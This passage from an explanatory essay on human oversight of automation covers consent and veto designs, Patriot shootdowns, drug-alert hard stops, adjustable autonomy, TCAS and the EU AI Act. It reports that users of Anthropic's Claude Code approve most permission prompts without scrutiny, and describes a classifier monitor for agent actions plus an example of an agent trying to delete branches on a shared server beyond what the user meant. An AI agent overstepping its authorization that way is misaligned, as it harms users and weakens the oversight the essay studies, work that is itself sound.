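Dekker and Woods also describe a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let problems grow because they didn't know how their own actions would interfere with the machine's automatic corrections. A veto is therefore easier to use when stopping the machine leaves things in a safe state. Stopping a weapon from firing usually does this, but after an autopilot is disconnected, someone has to fly the aircraft.

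### Comparing consent and veto

The experiments on these designs are small and seem to disagree. In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002), Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had 12 people supervise one, two or four simulated drones. The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for the others. Requiring a person's consent before the software acted had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and letting the person veto the software's actions.

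A veto looked better in an experiment reported in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005). Twelve people, nine of them military officers or trainees, each supervised four simulated drones with one of four versions of an aid. In the veto version, the software armed and fired the weapons when its rules allowed, and a countdown appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so that the person could stop the action. In the other versions, people had to give these commands themselves, and each target had a firing window of only 20 seconds.

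When orders changed often, people with the veto version scored significantly higher than people whose aid recommended schedule changes, but not significantly higher than people with the two simpler aids. Their drones also spent the least time waiting for attention. Most of the waiting in the experiment happened because people hadn't noticed that a drone needed them (63% of it when orders seldom changed and 72% when they changed often). Unnoticed requests are a serious weakness for a consent design, because the machine does nothing until the person notices.

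The main danger of the veto version was that a drone would fire on a target after a message had removed it from the orders. Mitchell and colleagues write in their summary that the veto version led to more of these wrong strikes, but only eight occurred in the whole experiment, and the versions did not differ significantly. The most basic version, in which people did all the firing, also seemed to produce more wrong strikes than the two versions in between.

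The two results don't contradict each other. Mitchell and colleagues compared veto with doing the work by hand. They didn't test consent, in which the software proposes each action and the person approves it. Only the experiment by Ruff and colleagues compared veto with consent, and a dozen participants are too few to settle which is better.

Consent also fails when people approve something they haven't understood. In Olson and Sarter (2001), *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. Pilots often missed these conflicts and let the machine proceed, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a problem with how the automation carried out an instruction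 when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) explains that pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check whether the machine is doing what they expected, so they don't look for anything extra. For example, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions for a descent when the pilot enters a new runway, even if it is parallel to the old one. A pilot who checks only the runway will find it correct and miss the deletion. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

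Automation can also make people slower to object later. Olson describes a 1999 study of a system that loaded air traffic control's instructions directly into the flight computer. Pilots using it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some tried to diagnose an autopilot fault. A prompt showing "climb 2,000 feet" would have been easier to check than one showing only the new altitude.

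### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot air defense system has a semiautomatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator has a limited time to veto the computer's decision. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that crews typically left the system in automatic mode, which gave them about 15 seconds to reject a decision.

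On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in friendly airspace. Two days later, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that hostile radar was targeting the aircraft and fired at the source, which was a Patriot battery. On April 2, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The two shootdowns killed three people.

Patriot radars were known to show false targets when several batteries operated near each other. Cummings and colleagues argue that 15 seconds was too short to both rule out a false target and check through another channel whether a real one was friendly. The Army later admitted that it had no standard for Patriot training, that its procedures for automatic mode were unclear, and that operators commonly lost track of what was in the air. The crews had the authority to stop a launch, but often lacked the knowledge and time to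 use it well.

Requiring consent would have changed what happened when an operator did nothing, but it would not have given the operator better information. Cummings and colleagues report the belief that problems in automatic mode caused the friendly-fire incidents. But in the British military's account of the Tornado case, the crew saw the symbol for an incoming anti-radiation missile, got no reply to an electronic identification request, and launched in self-defense. On that account, a person decided to fire, and the main problem was the wrong symbol on the screen.

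The case for veto is strongest against ballistic missiles, which leave little time and rarely resemble friendly aircraft. Suppose one proposed launch in 1,000 is wrong when the target looks like a ballistic missile, but one in four is wrong when it looks like an aircraft. When the crew doesn't respond, veto would be better against missiles unless a wrong launch did more than 999 times as much harm as a missed one. Against aircraft, the threshold would be three times as much harm. A crew could use veto for missiles and consent for aircraft, but this depends on the system classifying targets correctly, and in the Tornado case it put the aircraft in the wrong category.

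### Why people stop reading prompts

Software developers now face a similar choice many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and it originally required approval for most of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and it describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually pay less attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%.

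A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one proposal in 200 is wrong, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.5% of them. To measure how carefully people review, someone has to plant errors. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one permission prompt in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

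The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than they would with their own files. That could explain the low overall rate, but it doesn't easily explain the decline, because the stakes did not change during the session. Some of the decline could reflect which testers were measured, since those who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favor fewer interruptions, and used the results to support reducing them.

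These rates make it possible to estimate what reviewing costs. If one proposal in 200 is wrong, a reviewer sees 199 good ones for each bad one, and

minutes per error caught = minutes per review / (share of proposals that are wrong × chance of catching an error).

The table uses the testers' rates for a quick look. The review times and the careful reviewer's success rate are invented.

| | Quick look, early | Quick look, after 50 prompts | Careful check |
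|---|---|---|---|
| Time per proposal | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Chance of catching an error | 17% | 5% | 80% |
| Time to review 200 proposals | 17 minutes | 17 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Time per error caught | 98 minutes | 333 minutes | 250 minutes |
| Errors missed, of every 10 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 2 |

A quick look at each proposal seems efficient at first, although it misses most errors. Once the reviewer's attention fades, it misses almost all of them and takes more time per error caught than a careful check. But carefully checking 200 proposals takes more than three hours, and there is about a 37% chance that none of them contains an error. A reviewer who has read 200 harmless proposals in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

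People read some of what they are asked to approve. According to Anthropic, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably acceptable but not quite what the user wanted, so the two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of how careful users were. Still, plans appear far less often than permission requests and concern something the user has an opinion about.

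### Drug alerts and hard stops

The same problem affects trained professionals whose mistakes can kill. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous combinations of drugs, and doctors can usually override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%.

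Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of these overrides appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert. For example, a doctor may already know about an interaction and plan to monitor the patient for it. A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors ignore good warnings or that the software produces too many poor ones, and a hospital has to examine individual cases to find out which.

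A hospital can also make the warning nearly impossible to override. This reverses the usual confirmation step, because the person proposes an action and the software blocks it. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested such a hard stop in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert blocked almost all orders combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can increase warfarin's effect and cause bleeding.

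The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to work with or without the hard stop. A response counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group, compared with 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

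If the control group's rate had applied to the 194 alerts, about 26 would have succeeded, so the hard stop changed roughly 85 prescribing decisions. But most patients who take both drugs don't have a serious bleed. If one in 100 would have had one, changing 85 decisions would prevent fewer than one bleed on average. The hard stop also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. The trial did not measure how many bleeds the hard stop prevented, so it can't show whether the benefit outweighed the harm.

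A hard stop is easier to justify for an order that is never right, such as a dose that would kill any patient. If the order is occasionally necessary, the doctor needs a way to override the hard stop in time to treat the patient. A phone call to a pharmacist may be fast enough on a weekday afternoon but far too slow at night. Hospitals can time the override in a drill before they turn the hard stop on.

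### Asking only about risky actions

If people can read only a few prompts carefully, the prompts should concern the actions most likely to do serious harm. Suppose one proposal in 200 is wrong, and an automatic filter sends a reviewer 10 of every 200 proposals, including 90% of the wrong ones. About one in 11 of the proposals the reviewer sees is wrong. At one minute of careful checking per proposal, the reviewer spends about 14 minutes per error caught instead of 250. The filter and reviewer together catch 72% of the errors, compared with 80% when the reviewer carefully checks everything. Few people would keep up careful checking for 200 proposals, so the reviewer might well catch more errors with the filter than without it.

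Claude Code's newer auto mode follows this approach but involves people even less. According to Anthropic, reading files and editing them inside the project need no special check, partly because users can review edits with software that records earlier versions. A separate classifier model checks actions such as running commands or sending data elsewhere, and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to step in if it can't find one, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

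Whether an action can be undone is a sensible basis for deciding when to require confirmation. A user who can undo a bad edit in seconds loses little by finding it later, but a deleted database may be gone for good. Similarly, an emergency service could let software suggest and start a route automatically, since the driver can turn around, but require confirmation before a drug injection. The rule is less useful when the harm from waiting is also irreversible, as with a ballistic missile or a stopped heart.

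The filter also has to determine how far earlier consent extends. In Anthropic's example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a project. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The filter therefore treats anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. This rule is useful for any confirmation step because approval of a goal is easily mistaken for approval of every way to reach it.

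Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. In ordinary use, though, people no longer decide on each action, and are in charge only in that they set the task, can change the limits, and get a request when the automatic checks fail to resolve something.

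### Keeping confirmation active

A designer can instead make each confirmation harder to give without thinking, for example by having people type a reason. Like a decide-first design, this requires a thought of their own, but software can't easily distinguish a considered reason from "ok". A hurried doctor who sees the same box 30 times a day will probably find a phrase the software accepts. Typed reasons are more useful for rare actions, especially if a colleague reads them afterward.

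There is better evidence for making people identify the target of an action before it goes ahead. *Understanding and Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) tested two ways to keep clinicians from placing orders in the wrong patient's record. One displayed the patient's identity and required a click to confirm it. The other required clinicians to enter the patient's initials, sex and age. Compared with no extra step, the click reduced the odds of an apparent wrong-patient order by 16%, and entering the details reduced the odds by 40%.

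Entering the patient's details helps catch the mistake of choosing the wrong patient because the clinician has to recall the right one or look at the record. It doesn't catch the wrong drug ordered for the right patient. A prompt for a dangerous command should similarly make the user type the part most likely to be wrong, such as the name of the database to be deleted, rather than the word "confirm", which takes nearly as long to type but doesn't test for a mistake.

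In a read-back, one party repeats an instruction so the other can catch mistakes. Read-backs are standard in radio communication with pilots, and software can do something similar by restating a command in terms of its effects. Olson describes the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 on its way to Cali, Colombia. The crew had clearance to fly to a point called Rozo and entered "R" into the flight computer, where "R" stood for a radio beacon about 100 miles away near Bogotá. The crew, already descending among mountains, needed nearly a minute to realize that the aircraft had begun to turn almost completely around.

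A read-back of "direct to R" would only have repeated the mistake. A message such as "Turn left, almost 180 degrees, away from the airport" would have obviously conflicted with what the crew intended. It takes a few seconds to read, and the software needs to produce such a message only when an instruction has an unusual effect.

A second reviewer adds protection if they check the evidence independently. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of errors. If their checks are independent, together they catch 84%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and therefore checks properly only half the time, together they catch only 72%. The software can avoid some of this loss by hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has made theirs.

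Requiring two approvals also makes it more likely that nothing happens. If each reviewer independently has a 90% chance of responding within the decision window, both will respond only 81% of the time, so the share of proposals without full approval rises from 10% with one reviewer to 19% with two. This may be acceptable before police make an arrest, when waiting usually does little harm, but not before treatment for cardiac arrest. Having both people review at the same time reduces the delay.

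All these designs weaken with repetition, and people who find them tiresome may remove them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command. About half had written their own automatic approval rules, most of which were broad enough to allow almost anything. Confirmations that take extra effort are therefore best kept for a few important actions, where people are less tempted to remove them.

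### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, will soon require some of these protections for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some uses of AI in employment, education, policing and emergency dispatch. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

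Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that training does not reliably prevent the bias. The Article also requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator could ask for more than a warning. But it doesn't set a minimum time for review or a share of errors that overseers must catch.

The two-person rule is more specific and much narrower, applying to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate. False matches in these areas could be among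 the most harmful, but officers there may also have little time.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days earlier, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date as December 2, 2027, for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. The industry association Leaseurope gives August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it will not govern missile batteries or the approval of air strikes.

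## Letting control shift between person and machine

A confirmation step sets the division of work in advance, but the best division can change within minutes. A dispatcher might want to choose every ambulance's destination on a quiet morning but let software handle the minor calls after a train crash. Adjustable autonomy can be adaptable, where the person changes the division of work, or adaptive, where the machine does. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes adaptive automation as a real-time change in the degree of automation, triggered by conditions such as poor performance or a high workload. An approaching deadline or a rise in risk could also trigger the change.

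An adaptable system takes up some of the person's attention when they have least to spare, while an adaptive system avoids this but can change the person's job without warning.

### Calling a play

In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman argue that people should delegate to machines much as they delegate to other people. Their model is a sports team's playbook, which lets a quarterback start a complicated maneuver with one short phrase because every player already knows what it means.

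Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, describe a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft. It works as follows:

1. **Call a play.** The operator picks a named mission, such as "Airfield Denial."
2. **Fill in what the play requires.** This one needs a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, which the operator can mark on a map.
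3. **Set limits.** The operator may choose the aircraft, fix points on the route, or require or forbid particular steps.
4. **Hand over the rest.** Planning software fills in the missing details within those limits. If it can't, perhaps because the target is too far away for the fuel available, it reports the problem.
5. **Review the plan.** The operator can accept it or change it.
6. **Carry it out.** Other software makes small adjustments during the flight.

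The operator decides how much of step 3 to do. An operator with no time to spare could get a workable plan from five selections, while one with an hour could specify the mission almost maneuver by maneuver. This suits time pressure better than most designs do, because the same system works whether or not the operator is in a hurry.

Calling a prewritten play is quick, but it gives up some control over the details. A pilot who orders an unmanned aircraft to "reconnoiter" an area authorizes any route and speed that fit the play. This is safe only if the pilot knows what the play allows, so most of the work has to happen earlier, when people write the plays and practice with them.

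Miller and colleagues had not yet tested whether the design improved performance. In a later NASA study, *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Russell and colleagues had four dispatchers and two pilots monitor about 40 simulated aircraft, once with a set of new tools and once without. The tools included plays that stated what the software would do and what the person would do. Participants preferred the new tools and felt more confident in their choice of where to divert a flight (rating their confidence 7.8, compared with 6.3 without the tools). But they didn't always understand what a play was meant to achieve, which suggests that the labels can be hard to understand. Brandt and colleagues reported only ratings, so it's unclear whether participants also made better choices.

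*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) provides some evidence on performance. People supervised teams of up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. Those who could mix plays with manual steering did better than those limited to one or the other. Plays saved time in ordinary situations, and people could steer manually when no play fitted.

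### When the machine hands over a decision

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) studied the opposite arrangement, in which the software decides when to involve a person. They built assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each assistant could reschedule its user's meetings, order lunch and volunteer the user to give a talk. Users could judge better than the software whether they would make a meeting, but asking them was disruptive, and a user who didn't reply kept everyone else waiting.

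The first version learned from past answers when to ask, then waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in meeting rooms. The researchers added a rule that the software should act alone after five minutes without a reply. This helped but caused new failures. When one request timed out, the software wrongly canceled the group's weekly research meeting. Another assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

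A fixed time limit works badly when people's response times vary. Users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device. If the chance of an answer stays constant from minute to minute, as Scerri and colleagues assumed, 63% of users at their desks would answer within a five-minute limit, but only 8% of those on a handheld device would. The same limit would therefore leave most decisions to users at their desks, but the software would make nearly all decisions for those on a handheld device.

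Scerri and colleagues replaced the rule with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps for passing a decision between person and machine. Each step either gives someone control for a limited time or changes the schedule to make more time. "Ask the user, wait five minutes, postpone the meeting, then ask again" is one such strategy. At its simplest, the calculation behind it is

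value of waiting = (quality of the person's decision × chance of an answer in time) − cost of delay.

The quality of a decision depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. The full calculation adds up the values for every moment the answer might arrive, and includes the value of what the machine does if no answer comes.

Suppose a sensor reports smoke in a road tunnel. The software could order a full evacuation or dismiss the alarm, but it can't easily distinguish smoke from truck exhaust, while an operator with a camera can. Say the operator's decision is worth 100 points and the software's 50. There is a 60% chance that the operator answers within 30 seconds. If the operator doesn't, there is a 70% chance of an answer in the next two minutes.

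In this example, which uses invented numbers, the first 30 seconds of delay carry a penalty of 5 points. The penalty rises to 60 points for the next two minutes because more cars drive in and a fire would spread. The software can also stop traffic by turning the entrance lights red, which it can reverse at any time. Stopping traffic adds a 10-point penalty but reduces the two delay penalties to 2 and 15 points.

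If the operator hasn't answered after 30 seconds, waiting two more minutes gives a decision worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85 points on average, before subtracting the penalty for the delay.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides immediately | 50 | 50 |
| Ask and wait 30 seconds, then the software decides | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 − 5 | 75 |
| Ask and wait 2.5 minutes, then the software decides | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (85 − 60) − 5 | 65 |
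| Stop traffic immediately, ask and wait 2.5 minutes, then the software decides | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (85 − 15) − 2 − 10 | 76 |
| Ask and wait 30 seconds, stop traffic and wait two more minutes, then the software decides | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (85 − 15 − 10) − 5 | 79 |

The best plan is to ask the operator, wait 30 seconds, and then, if there is no answer, stop traffic and keep waiting. The operator usually answers in time for the tunnel to stay open. If not, stopping traffic causes a small, reversible disruption but keeps the important decision open.

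Stopping traffic after 30 seconds is worthwhile only if the operator is more than 50% likely to answer in the next two minutes. Otherwise the software should decide without waiting. In one version of their model, Scerri and colleagues similarly found that gaining time was most useful when the chance of an answer was neither very low nor very high, because extra time doesn't help if the person is absent or would answer promptly anyway.

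Their analysis also shows when a time limit makes sense. The machine should take a decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over its own. If each extra minute does the same harm and the chance of an answer stays constant, the position after ten minutes of silence is the same as at the start, so a machine that was right to begin waiting should wait indefinitely. A time limit helps when each extra minute does more harm than the last, as in the tunnel, or when silence suggests that the person isn't there.

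The improved assistants made thousands of these decisions over several months, and Scerri and colleagues judged the decisions consistently sensible. But a badly timed meeting does little harm, and the researchers had plenty of experience with how quickly their colleagues answered. An emergency service would need to estimate response times during a disaster, when it has the least data and its staff are busiest. The users also wanted a say in when the software consulted them, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions in advance, which made the adaptive system partly adaptable.

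### Comparing adaptable, adaptive and fixed automation

An adaptive system can outperform one that gives the same help all the time. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) had people identify targets, plan routes, answer messages and watch a map for changes. Some got no help identifying targets, some got fixed help, and others got help only if they had been missing too many changes on the map.

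People with either kind of help noticed more changes, understood the situation better and reported a lower workload than people without it. The adaptive version improved change detection and workload more than the fixed one did. This is good evidence for giving help to people who are falling behind. But the software could measure who was falling behind only because the researchers had planted the changes and knew the right answers. In a dispatch center, no one knows at the time which calls the staff are misjudging.

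Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, compared the two kinds of flexible system. People who set the level of automation themselves noticed more changes and were more confident in their decisions than people whose level depended on their performance. They also had a higher workload. Choosing the level may have kept them more involved in the task, but the extra work could be a serious drawback for someone already overloaded.

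Temporarily returning to manual work may be the most useful change for helping people catch the machine's failures. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. In the first 40 minutes, they detected few of the system's failures. Some then had to monitor the engines themselves for 10 minutes before the automation resumed. Afterward, they detected significantly more failures than people who had relied on the automation throughout.

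Giving everyone the 10 minutes of manual work had about the same effect as giving it only to those who had been monitoring poorly. A fixed schedule is therefore a reasonable substitute for software that tries to measure attention, and is much easier to build. It also lowers the machine's autonomy during a calm period, when mistakes are easier to correct.

### What happens when high automation fails

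People get worse at a job they have stopped doing, and flexible automation has to account for this. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured this with 56 engineering students, who ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, they had to find the fault, order a repair and control the system by hand until the repair was finished.

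One group of 14 worked without an aid. The other three groups had an aid that diagnosed the fault. For one of these groups, the aid also listed what to do, and for another, it carried out the whole response once the person approved it. Near the end, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Everyone then had to work manually.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and list of actions | Diagnosis and action after approval |
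|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to order the right repair | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Average time oxygen was out of range | 143 seconds | 138 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Manual control afterward, compared with the start | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

The most automated aid gave the best results while it worked. People using it were faster partly because they skipped more of the laborious checks that the most complex faults required. They also missed out on practice and, unlike the other groups, did not get better at controlling the system by hand.

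Automating less did not clearly protect people from the wrong diagnosis. Depending on the aid, 36% to 50% of people followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 people without an aid identified the fault correctly. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference between the three aids, but all three were clearly worse than no aid in this case. Switching a system from "act" to "advise" in a crisis may therefore do little to help people catch its mistakes, because they still see its diagnosis on the screen.

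Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to reject it. They spent less time on each reading than the people who caught the error and slowed down when the data didn't fit. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that seeing the aid fail affected people more strongly than seeing it succeed. This is a reason to let people experience the aid failing during training.

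Wider evidence shows the same pattern in routine work and recovery. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. "DOA" means degree of automation. In their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it failed and people had to take over. The method ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so these figures show how consistent the direction of the effects was, not how large they were.

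The meta-analysis suggests that the danger rises sharply when a machine goes from describing a situation to choosing the action. In experiments that compared these two kinds of aid, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same three researchers in Berlin. In one of them, the life-support experiment, people lost practice only when the machine also carried out the actions. The results therefore don't establish at what point the danger rises, and they aren't a strong argument for status displays.

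Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, dispute the whole pattern. They tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room and found no support for it. Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in this experiment never failed. A plant valve failed while the aid for managing the plant kept working, and they see no reason why a working aid would make people worse at handling a broken valve. They add that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the pattern.

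The reply is convincing about this experiment, but it doesn't settle whether results from simple laboratory tasks carry over to complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that they may not, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Only three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real work. Researchers were still arguing in 2024 about what should count as an automation failure.

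If the pattern does hold for professionals, it creates a problem for any system that hands control back when it can't handle a situation. The person then gets the hardest cases with the least warning, after a long period without practice. The tunnel software should therefore stop the traffic before it hands over control because of a failing sensor, so that the tunnel isn't filling with cars when the operator takes over.

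### Collision avoidance

All these arrangements need time for control to pass between person and machine. When two airliners are about to collide, there may be less than half a minute. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) first shows the pilots where the other aircraft is on a status display. If the danger grows, it gives a single command, such as "climb" or "descend," typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. Pilots should respond within about five seconds.

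The usual rate of climb or descent is 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With 25 seconds left, a pilot who responds after five seconds moves the aircraft by about 500 feet, ignoring the time it takes to change direction. Thinking for another 10 seconds cuts that to 250 feet.

A list of options would also be dangerous here, even if pilots could read it quickly. The two aircraft have to move in different directions, and the pilots can't see each other's choices. If each crew independently chose to climb or descend with equal probability, they would choose the same direction half the time. The two TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend." A pilot who follows their own judgment breaks this coordination, even if it would have been reasonable judgment for a single aircraft.

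On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. According to the 2004 report by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the air traffic controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev crew had already begun to descend and kept descending. The controller, who didn't know about the TCAS commands, repeated the instruction to descend.

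The Tupolev crew followed a controller with outdated information instead of TCAS, and the rules of the time did not make clear which to obey. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The question is settled in advance because a crew with 36 seconds can't settle it well. Some Airbus aircraft go further and let the autopilot fly the TCAS maneuver, though the pilot can disconnect it.

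Even a perfect command can't help a pilot who is unconscious or looking the wrong way. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began using in F-16 fighters in 2014, constantly compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When only an immediate recovery would avoid a crash, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In 2016, it saved a student pilot who had passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

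The system takes very little control from the pilot because it acts only when the pilot has almost no time left to decide. A pilot who is flying low on purpose can keep doing so, and one who notices the danger and pulls up will never trigger it. The pilot can also override the recovery. An earlier warning would give the pilot more time to respond but would go off during many safe maneuvers, and pilots who found it a nuisance might turn it off.

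This is the strongest case for automatic action, and it depends on three unusual facts: the machine can predict a crash into a mountain very accurately, waiting until the last moment does almost no harm, and a brief climb is nearly always safe. In the tunnel, by contrast, the sensor doesn't reliably distinguish smoke from exhaust, delay does harm from the start, and an unnecessary evacuation could injure people. A shortage of time doesn't by itself justify automatic action if the machine is likely to be wrong and its action can't be undone.

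### Changing the setting in a crisis

In less clear-cut emergencies, someone still has to decide when the machine should do more. Leaving this decision to the person works badly if they are too busy to think of it, as several participants were in Boussemart and colleagues' missile-planning experiment.

Letting the machine decide when to take over requires a reliable sign that the person is struggling. Suppose a dispatcher is overloaded 5% of the time, and software that monitors their work detects 90% of the overloaded periods but also reacts to 10% of the normal ones. In every 1,000 periods, it would take over tasks correctly in 45 and unnecessarily in 95, so about two-thirds of the takeovers would interrupt a dispatcher who was coping well. A deadline or a count of waiting calls is a cruder trigger than a measure of mental strain, but the dispatcher can anticipate when it will shift control.

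A sensible compromise is to agree beforehand on when control will shift, as with TCAS. A dispatch center could decide that once ten calls are waiting, the software will assign ambulances to minor injuries and announce that it is doing so. Dispatchers could turn this on earlier or turn it off. During a disaster, they would only need to recognize a division of work they had practiced, instead of designing a new one.

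Lowering the setting again needs its own rule. An overloaded dispatcher has a clear reason to hand over work, but less reason to take it back once the rush ends, because the software is still doing the job and taking over means more effort. People can leave a high setting on by default, as the Patriot crews did. The extra autonomy could expire at the end of the incident or the shift, after the software lists what it has done and what is still in progress. It shouldn't expire on a fixed timer, which might return 20 ambulances to a dispatcher at the busiest moment.

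People who use AI agents for programming tend to give them more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

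Experienced users approve fewer individual steps, which could be a reasonable response to a tool that usually works or a gradual loss of caution. They also interrupt more, which makes carelessness less likely to be the whole explanation, since people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. But they may also take on harder tasks, where there is more to interrupt, and an interruption may only add a detail the user forgot to mention. The figures don't measure how many serious mistakes experienced or newer users caught.

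They also don't show how often people lower the setting again after a mistake or before a risky task. Watching can replace approval with little downside for edits that are easy to undo, but it is a poor replacement when an action does damage before the person can notice it.

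## Human approval at high volume in military targeting

Nobody can undo a missile strike, so watching the machine and stepping in afterward can't replace approving each strike in advance. The US and Israeli militaries both say people still make these decisions. But in their recent wars, software has helped them find targets so quickly that approval may sometimes have become a formality.

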